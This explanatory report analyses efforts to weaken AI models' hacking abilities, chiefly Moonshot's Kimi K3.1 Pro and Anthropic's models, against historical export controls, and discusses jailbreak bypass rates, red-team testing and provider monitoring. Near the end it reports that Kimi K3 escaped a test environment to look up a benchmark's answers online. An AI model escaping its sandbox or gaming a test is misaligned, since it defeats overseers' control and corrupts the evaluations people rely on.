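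Opus 4.7 was less advanced than Mythos Preview at hacking, but it was also less capable in general, so it would probably have been the weaker hacker anyway. A comparison with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, would also be inconclusive, because Opus 4.7 was notably better at software engineering, which usually makes a model better at hacking too. If Opus 4.7 had only matched Opus 4.6 on a hacking test, Anthropic might have cancelled a large gain, or the improvement in software engineering might not have made the model better at hacking.

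Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both score 60% on a hacking test and Mythos Preview scores 80%. If ordinary training would have taken Opus 4.7 to 70%, Anthropic lowered its score by ten points, and the other ten points of the gap exist because Mythos is a better model. If ordinary training would have left Opus 4.7 at 60%, Anthropic removed nothing. Because the three scores are the same in both cases, Anthropic could only tell the cases apart by training a second Opus 4.7 without trying to weaken its hacking and testing the two side by side.

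Opus 4.7 also came with the first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals apply to use the model for legitimate hacking work. If Anthropic continued the training experiment in later Opus models, the effect was small. By November, Opus 5.5 outscored September's Mythos 5.1 on one hacking test when Anthropic switched off its safeguards.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

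Beijing-based Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's V3, but about four times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as K3 with much more training added at the end.

Developers usually train a large model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large, general collection. It may then go through mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

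Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming material.

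K3.1 Pro started from K3, so the filtering apparently did not cover K3's original pretraining data. Anything K3 had learned about security at that stage was still in the weights. To remove it by filtering, Moonshot would have had to filter the pretraining data too and train the model again from scratch, which is the most expensive part of the work.

Moonshot also trained a version by the same recipe but without removing the security material. The two versions differ only in that material, so comparing their scores directly measures the effect of the removal, a comparison that is missing for Opus 4.7.

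### The exploit test

Moonshot tested both versions on xdev-bench-hard, an internal set of tasks built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. Antipov (2026) describes the tasks in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. The model receives a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint. It has to write an exploit that lets it run code of its choosing in an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden string as proof. It gets three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or how much it writes.

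| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, but the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about 17%. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% of tasks to 19%.

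Allowing three attempts per task also hides part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and each attempt had an independent chance of success, the unfiltered model would succeed about 54% of the time on a single attempt and the released model about 43%. The released model would then need a little over four attempts per task to solve 90.5% of the tasks, and an attacker can usually make a fourth attempt. But some tasks are much harder than others, and the released model may be unable to solve a few of them however often it tries.

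The removal's practical effect is smaller still because an attacker can instead download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also an open model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) includes that model's score. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have beaten V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points, so the removal denied only that margin to an attacker who could use either model, at least on this test.

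Kimi scored 81% on a test that supplies a hint and the source code of a program with a known flaw. A real attacker may have to find the flaw first, often without the source code, so the score does not mean that Kimi can break into eight out of ten programs, as Antipov points out. Outsiders cannot run the test because Moonshot has not published it.

Tests of the earlier K3 give some idea of how hard Moonshot's tasks are. The UK AI Security Institute and the American government's CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 produced a complete exploit in none of the tasks, while the American models did so in 20. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, cautions that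 its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it is based on this one test.

K3 therefore solved a third of Moonshot's tasks outright but none of ExploitBench's. The hints and generous limits probably make Moonshot's test much easier. K3.1 Pro would probably score well below 81% on ExploitBench, though it might still score far higher than K3.

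The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated network of about 20 computers, a job they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The network had no defenders, so even a complete run would not show that K3 could get through a network monitored by a company's security staff.

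### Why coding skill brings hacking skill back

An exploit is a program, and writing one takes many ordinary programming skills. A programmer fixing a crash has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, run it, study what went wrong and try again. Exploiting the same crash involves most of these steps. A model that practises debugging will therefore learn much of what it needs to write exploits, even if its developer deletes every exploit from the training data.

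Hacking also takes persistence. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. K3 kept track of its progress, correctly interpreted its tools' output and recovered when an approach failed. A model needs these abilities for any long task on a computer, and they are what AI companies most want to improve.

Moonshot's figures support this explanation. Even with the security material removed, the added training raised the score from 33.3% to 81.0%, or 47.7 of the possible 57.2 points. So about five sixths of the improvement did not depend on the removed material. According to Antipov, Moonshot concluded that progress in programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions makes a model better at hacking even when nobody trains it to hack.

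Some of the 47.7 points may have other causes, however. Moonshot's filter could have missed some security material, since public code contains many unlabelled fixes for security flaws. The new training may also have taught the model to use security knowledge left over from K3's pretraining. In either case, a more thorough removal would have lowered the score further, but Moonshot's comparison cannot show by how much.

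K3 itself may be an example of unplanned data removal. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder thinks K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. Fable's classifiers withhold most hacking answers, so a model trained on its answers would learn a lot about programming but little about exploits. If that happened to K3, the weakness lasted about three months, until Moonshot added more training. But K3 may simply have been a weaker model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about three weeks when K3 came out, which left little time to copy it.

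The overlap with useful work also limits how much a developer can remove. If Moonshot had also taken out debugging exercises, it would probably have lowered the hacking score further, but it would have damaged the skill that most customers pay for. The released model, K3.1 Pro, was evidently still strong at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of difficult computing tasks that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. These scores do not show whether the unfiltered version was even better.

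### Staying behind public models

Moonshot judged the remaining skill acceptable by comparing K3.1 Pro with other companies' models. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). According to Maier, Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models (those with private weights) that had been publicly available for at least three months.

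The reasoning is that a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is on general sale, and that defenders will have had three months to use the stronger model to find and repair flaws. Moonshot also argued that open weights help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that hardly anyone examines, and that it is better for such abilities to spread gradually.

This argument has a serious weakness because the companies that sell the strongest closed models block much of their hacking ability. In late October, for example, more than three months after Fable 5 became public, ordinary customers could not get it to write exploits. If Moonshot counts the full ability of such a model, including what is blocked, an open-weight model can be weaker at hacking than Fable and still give the public more help with it.

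The three-month lag is also shorter than usual. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that recent open models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2's performance was closest to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. Moonshot's rule would therefore have let open models get closer to the best closed ones than they already were. It would restrict only a company that was catching up unusually fast, as Moonshot was.

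The rule also sets no fixed limit on hacking ability, so whenever a closed model improves, Moonshot can publish a model three months later that is better at hacking. That would be reasonable if defenders could repair their software at the same pace, but in October 2026 they were struggling. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October", and cites a report that incident responders were under strain. K3.1 Pro was not among the open models that could have contributed, because its weights were not yet public. Their release a few days later gave attackers another capable model at a bad time for defenders.

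Maier takes Moonshot's argument seriously but objects that outsiders cannot check the crucial comparison, because Moonshot used an internal test. He still considers the figures valuable and suggests that other developers could publish the same comparison. If a company released only the score of 81%, outsiders could not tell whether it had removed anything.

Moonshot may also have been thinking of its own government. The week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment at the time, but such rules could matter a great deal to Moonshot because anyone in the world can download open weights.

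### Whether the removal lasts

The best evidence on how hard it is to restore what a developer removed from a model comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of the models, they first filtered the training data to remove documents that could help someone create a biological threat. They used a list of terms to find suspicious documents, then checked those documents with a small AI model. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

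The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and were no worse at unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 long books. This was more than ten times as much training as was resisted by models that had learned the material and then received training meant to suppress it.

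The difference makes sense because a model trained to forget may still have most of the knowledge in its weights, so a little further training can bring it back. A model that never read the material has to learn it from scratch. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find.

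These results may not carry over to hacking. Making a dangerous virus depends partly on specialised facts, which a model cannot easily pick up by studying other subjects. Hacking depends more on general skill. The models in the study were also about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a larger model may be better at working out missing facts from what it has read on related subjects.

Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI took the role of an attacker and fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one trained on biology tasks with access to web browsing and the other trained on hacking challenges. Both performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Compared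 with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it was not a substantial advance.

OpenAI had filtered some dangerous biology and chemistry out of the models' pretraining data, but it did not compare them with unfiltered versions, so the study does not show how much the filter helped. Even specialists with plenty of computing power could not make up for the underlying model's limits by training it on hacking. This fits Moonshot's finding that general ability matters more than security material, so OpenAI's result gives little reassurance about K3.1 Pro, which is a far more capable model to start from.

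Antipov notes that Moonshot has not shown how hard it would be to restore the hacking skill it removed. The size of K3.1 Pro makes this somewhat harder. If training took 12 bytes of memory per parameter, as it did for DeepSeek's V3, retraining the whole model would require about 33,600 GB, the memory of nearly 240 H200 chips. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need far less memory. A government or a large criminal group could probably afford either approach, and if someone published the retrained model, others could download it.

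However, an attacker may not need to restore the model's lost hacking ability, because the released version already solves 81% of Moonshot's tasks. Matching the unfiltered version would add only 9.5 percentage points, and training specifically for hacking might add somewhat more. Moonshot's other main safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is weak. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass. Moonshot can strengthen both safeguards in its next model but has no way to recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

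## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares seven weakened versions. A bypass means somebody openly got around a limit or managed without what the limit withheld. Withdrawal means the owner gave up the limit or replaced it. The table omits Claude Opus 4.7 because Anthropic never published how much of the model's hacking skill it removed.

| Weakened version | Limit and gap | First public bypass | Withdrawal | Who ended it | Harm that remained |
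|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit software, 1992 | 40-bit keys abroad, 128-bit at home | 3 years | 6 years | Clinton administration, under pressure from Congress | Web servers open to attack until at least 2016 |
| Secret European ciphers, 1990s | TEA1: 32 bits out of an advertised 80 | Under 10 years (A5/2), 13 (GEA-1), 28 (TEA1) | About 15 years (A5/2, GEA-1); replacements after 28 (TEA1) | ETSI and mobile industry bodies | Old phones and radios still in use |
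| GPS Selective Availability, 1990 | 100 m for civilians, 21 m for the military | 5 years or less | 10 years | President Clinton | None from the error itself |
| A800 and H800, 2022 | Links cut to 400 GB/s from 600 and 900 | About 2 years | 1 year | US government, by banning the chips | Chips already sold kept working |
| H20, 2023 | 15% of the H100's computing power | None needed for running models | 17 months, then reversed | US government, then China's | Chips already sold kept working |
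| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | 3 days (minor) | In force; loosened after 12 weeks | Nobody yet | False alarms for legitimate users |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 81% on an exploit test instead of 90.5% | Weeks (refusals only) | Impossible for downloaded copies | Nobody | Most of the hacking skill, in public hands |

A limit can still affect some users after others have found a way around it. Companies were selling GPS corrections in most of the populated world by 1995, but drivers without them had to put up with the error until 2000. With the A800 and H800, the policy changed before the best public evidence appeared. The American government banned the chips 14 months before DeepSeek published V3, which still shows better than any other public source how little the slower links mattered.

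The bypass times in the table are not fully comparable. The history of the older limits is complete, while Fable 5 is six months old and K3.1 Pro is six weeks old. Nobody had publicly broken 40-bit encryption after six months either. The table also includes only public bypasses, and an intelligence agency that could read TEA1 radio traffic in the 1990s would have had no reason to announce it.

Seven cases are too few to prove what makes a limit last, but enough to test five common explanations. Each explanation fits some cases and fails on others.

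### Whether substitutes existed

Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the simplest explanation, which is that a limit fails when people can get the same thing elsewhere. Anyone who wants the hacking skill that Moonshot removed can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scores higher on the same test.

The H800 does not fit this pattern, because Chinese developers had no comparable chip from another supplier in 2023 and the limit still did little to stop them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes an expert who thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That estimate looks too high. DeepSeek's chips were idle for about a tenth of each training step, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip moved data instead of calculating. Even if an H100 would have avoided both losses, an H800 would still have done about three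 quarters as much work (0.9 × 112/132), so about 1,300 H800s would have matched 1,000 H100s. A company with weaker engineers would have needed more, but probably not 3,000.

A substitute may also suit ordinary customers but be of little use to the people a limit is meant to stop. On 13 June 2026, the day after the American government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. A company that had used Fable for programming could reasonably switch to GLM-5.2, but the model could not give an attacker Mythos 5's hacking skill. Clark quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that in a simulated hacking operation with many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The shutdown therefore gave Anthropic's customers a reason to leave when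 attackers had no equivalent model to download.

### Whether the owner kept control

A company that still runs its technology as a service can repair a limit for everyone at once. Anthropic deployed a new classifier for every Fable 5 user within three weeks of the government's order. The old export ciphers, by contrast, were still in many web servers after 15 years. Anthropic expected from the start that it would have to keep making repairs. According to its account of the redeployment, it doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch, and later invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and set up a team to watch for reports day and night.

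Keeping control of a technology after release does not always keep it weakened. Under Selective Availability, the Air Force controlled every GPS satellite and could change the error in the civilian signal whenever it liked, but it could not stop people from correcting that error with differential GPS.

Control therefore explains which effects remain after a limit is lifted better than it explains how long the limit lasts. When the government switched off Selective Availability, the harm to civilian accuracy ended that night. Where customers owned the product, as with browsers, radios and chips, a later change in policy did not affect the units already sold.

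### Whether the threshold measured the right thing

The H20 is the clearest case of a badly chosen measure. The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's fast memory made it very good at running AI models.

A limit based on a good measure can still fail. The NSA wanted to know how much work it would take to read a message, and key length measures this exactly for a sound cipher. The 40-bit limit failed because computers improved and the government did not raise it.

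Moonshot's measure was better than any in the chip rules because writing a working exploit is close to the harm the company wanted to reduce. But measuring this skill accurately did not help Moonshot remove much of it.

### Whether legitimate users bore the cost

Limits are likely to end sooner when they hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The 40-bit rule fits this pattern well, since American software companies knew which sales they were losing, formed a lobby with civil liberties groups, and won over a majority of the House of Representatives. Fable 5 fits less clearly because Anthropic had said at launch that its blocks were stricter than ideal and that it meant to narrow them. Programmers and biologists complained about false alarms, and Anthropic loosened the blocks after 12 weeks.

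The explanation does not hold for TEA1. Its users faced a more serious risk than any shopper with a 40-bit browser, but they did not know the key had been shortened, so they could not object.

Users also need some influence to get a limit lifted. The June directive barred foreign nationals, including many of the people who build American AI models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70%. Some of them will have become American citizens, but the order still denied a large part of the industry's workforce access to its best models, and it lasted 18 days. Security teams abroad had less influence in Washington and were still waiting for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

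### Whether outside progress overtook the limit

Progress clearly overtook 40-bit keys, which a university's idle machines could break in hours by 1997.

The limit on the A800 and H800 was set in the wrong place from the beginning, rather than overtaken by later technology. The American government banned both chips after a year, when they were still among the best in the world. Breaking TEA1 did not require faster computers either, because its 32-bit key was already short enough to search in the 1990s.

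AI progresses quickly enough to make any fixed limit obsolete within months. The score of Moonshot's best open model on the company's exploit test more than doubled in three months, even with the security material removed. A company's own cheaper products can also catch up, as Opus 5.5 did with Mythos 5.1.

### CoCom, the Cold War precedent

The longest test of technology controls began in 1949, when the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep technology with military uses from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which came to include Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, such as computers and machine tools. CoCom operated without a treaty until it closed in 1994. It mainly withheld products instead of weakening them, but its lists also set technical limits, and members could sell equipment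 below those limits.

*The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by AI policy researchers Galeev and Sastry, concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". However, most of the article describes smuggling and weak enforcement, and it later suggests that CoCom had mixed results despite nearly ideal conditions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* is more doubtful. It argues that CoCom clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, since the Soviets threatened NATO for four decades. If the purpose was only to keep the West ahead in military technology, the article finds CoCom's success less clear, though the West did stay ahead and the controls plausibly helped.

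Estimates of the American lead vary widely. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls and so was judging his own programme, estimated that the controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later used papers from a KGB engineer to calculate that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates cover slightly different fields, but it is odd that the same department put the lead at no more than five years in 1978 and later calculated that it had been at least ten in the mid-1970s.

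AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* suggests that the best indirect sign of CoCom's effect is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against it. The lobbying shows that Soviet officials thought the controls were doing them some harm, but not how much. Governments also sometimes lobby against measures that are mostly an insult.

The Soviet Union obtained a lot of restricted technology anyway. In 1982 a deputy director of the CIA said that about three quarters of the militarily significant Western technology it acquired had come through Soviet intelligence services. In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier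 Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. One willing supplier could therefore make others more willing to sell, in addition to providing the technology itself.

The Soviet Union was held back mostly by its difficulty in using the technology it obtained. Factory managers were rewarded for meeting quotas, which they risked missing if they stopped work to install new equipment. Ministries and intelligence agencies bid against each other for the same Western computers. According to AFSA, a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers.

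This makes CoCom a weaker precedent for AI than its supporters suggest. A stolen milling machine was useful only to a factory that could install, maintain and use it. Someone who downloads an AI model needs suitable computers and some skill, but does not have to reorganise a factory. The model can also explain much of what they need to know. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Chinese companies, unlike Soviet ones, are good at absorbing and improving foreign technology. If the weakness of the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to preserve the Western lead, similar controls should achieve less against a more capable rival.

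CoCom's lists also grew and went out of date. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that, as *The Economist* observed, anyone could buy in a thousand places. Presidents used the controls to punish or reward Soviet behaviour, and companies complained that they could not plan around restrictions that were repeatedly imposed and lifted. Nvidia's customers later had the same problem with the H20. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the American government allowed the chip again in August 2025, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. A limit that officials will trade away may be useful in negotiations, but it cannot reliably prevent anyone from getting a capability.

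### The argument over controlling AI models

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the June directive as the first American export control on an AI model, rather than on the chips used to train one. Writers soon compared it with earlier controls. *The crypto wars are back*, a post on the blog of the security company Corgea, likens it to the encryption rules. Corgea argues that the mathematics was public, determined adversaries built or bought strong encryption anyway, and the rules mainly handicapped American companies.

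This comparison overstates how badly the encryption rules failed, since the National Research Council thought they had slowed the spread of encryption. It also fits open-weight models much better than Mythos 5. Anyone with a personal computer could run PGP from its published source code, but rebuilding Mythos 5 from a description of how it works would take an enormous amount of computing power, and Anthropic has not released its weights.

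Graylin, a technology fellow at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former budget chief for the American intelligence agencies, base their argument on the chip controls instead. They write that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They also point to OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

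Neither fact is conclusive. OpenRouter's customers often choose a model for its price, so its traffic is a poor measure of which models are most capable. The gap could also have narrowed faster without the controls, and DeepSeek's own engineers said that policy restrictions had kept their cluster small. Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that Z.ai timed its release as a response to the directive. That may be true, but the company could not have trained GLM-5.2 that quickly, so its customers would have had the model soon anyway.

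Their argument about trust is stronger. A government that can cut off a service overnight gives every foreign customer a reason to look for another supplier. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that even the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted independence. Europeans drew a similar conclusion from Selective Availability when deciding whether to build Galileo. Bove called the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), which would not have reassured a foreign company considering whether to rely on Fable.

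The two sides partly address different questions. Galeev and Sastry credit CoCom with helping to preserve a lead, while Graylin and Rosenwasser deny that the United States can contain AI. Both could be right, because a control can delay a rival without containing it. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with Mythos 5's skills could give an attacker real advantages if its safeguards failed, and that export controls could then be justifiable. Galeev and Sastry warn against controls that other suppliers do not share, citing a former head of the Bureau of Industry and Security who compared them to "damming half the river". China's AI companies are suppliers outside such controls, and they publish their models' weights.

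### How AI models differ from the older technologies

The most useful difference is that a company can watch how people use a model on its own servers. The Air Force did not know who was receiving its signals, and Netscape could not see what people did with a browser they had downloaded. Goldberg tested his key search on his university's machines without warning anyone. An attacker who wants to jailbreak Fable 5 has to practise on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic keeps the requests for 30 days to look for patterns. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short hacking task and could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. A real attacker who tried this would leave Anthropic a long record of requests.

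Monitoring also has drawbacks. Customers have to let the company store or check what they write. The company sees only the part of an attack that passes through its service, so an attacker can use Fable for the harmless-looking steps and another model for the rest.

Moonshot gives up this kind of oversight when it publishes a model's weights. It made K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so it was the only company running the model for at most 12 days. A longer interval would have let Moonshot watch for misuse and fix problems before they became permanent. Problems can emerge late. Constantin reports that in August, the month after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the model escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

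Nobody could recall the H800s that Nvidia had sold to China, just as nobody can recall released model weights, but the number of chips was fixed and they fell further behind newer ones each year. People can copy weights any number of times at almost no cost, so a mistake in an open-weight release is harder to contain than a mistake in an exported chip. Moonshot's limit is also permanent, which gives it one advantage over Fable's, because a jailbreak alone cannot bring back knowledge that Moonshot really removed.

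Weakening an AI model also puts different people at risk than weakening encryption did. Encryption protects its user, so a 40-bit key endangered the person who relied on it. When a model refuses to write exploits, the harm is indirect and falls on people whose software keeps flaws that a better-equipped defender would have found. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can point to the break-in that an unrestricted model would have prevented.

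Finally, some AI limits, such as the restricted release of Mythos Preview, are meant only to give defenders time. Intelligence officials also defended the encryption rules as a delay, but that delay only let the NSA keep reading messages for a few more years. Software flaws that defenders fix during a delay stay fixed, so such a limit can succeed even if it lasts only a few months, as long as defenders use the time well.

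The progress of open models largely determines how long defenders have, because an attacker who cannot get past Fable's classifiers can wait for a model without them. Clark quotes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months, which would mean open models match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, introduced in July, was far behind the leading American models on the exploit-writing test that NIST reported. K3.1 Pro is much stronger, but Moonshot's own test does not show how much of the gap remains. Defenders were already struggling in October and may need more time than the estimate gives them.
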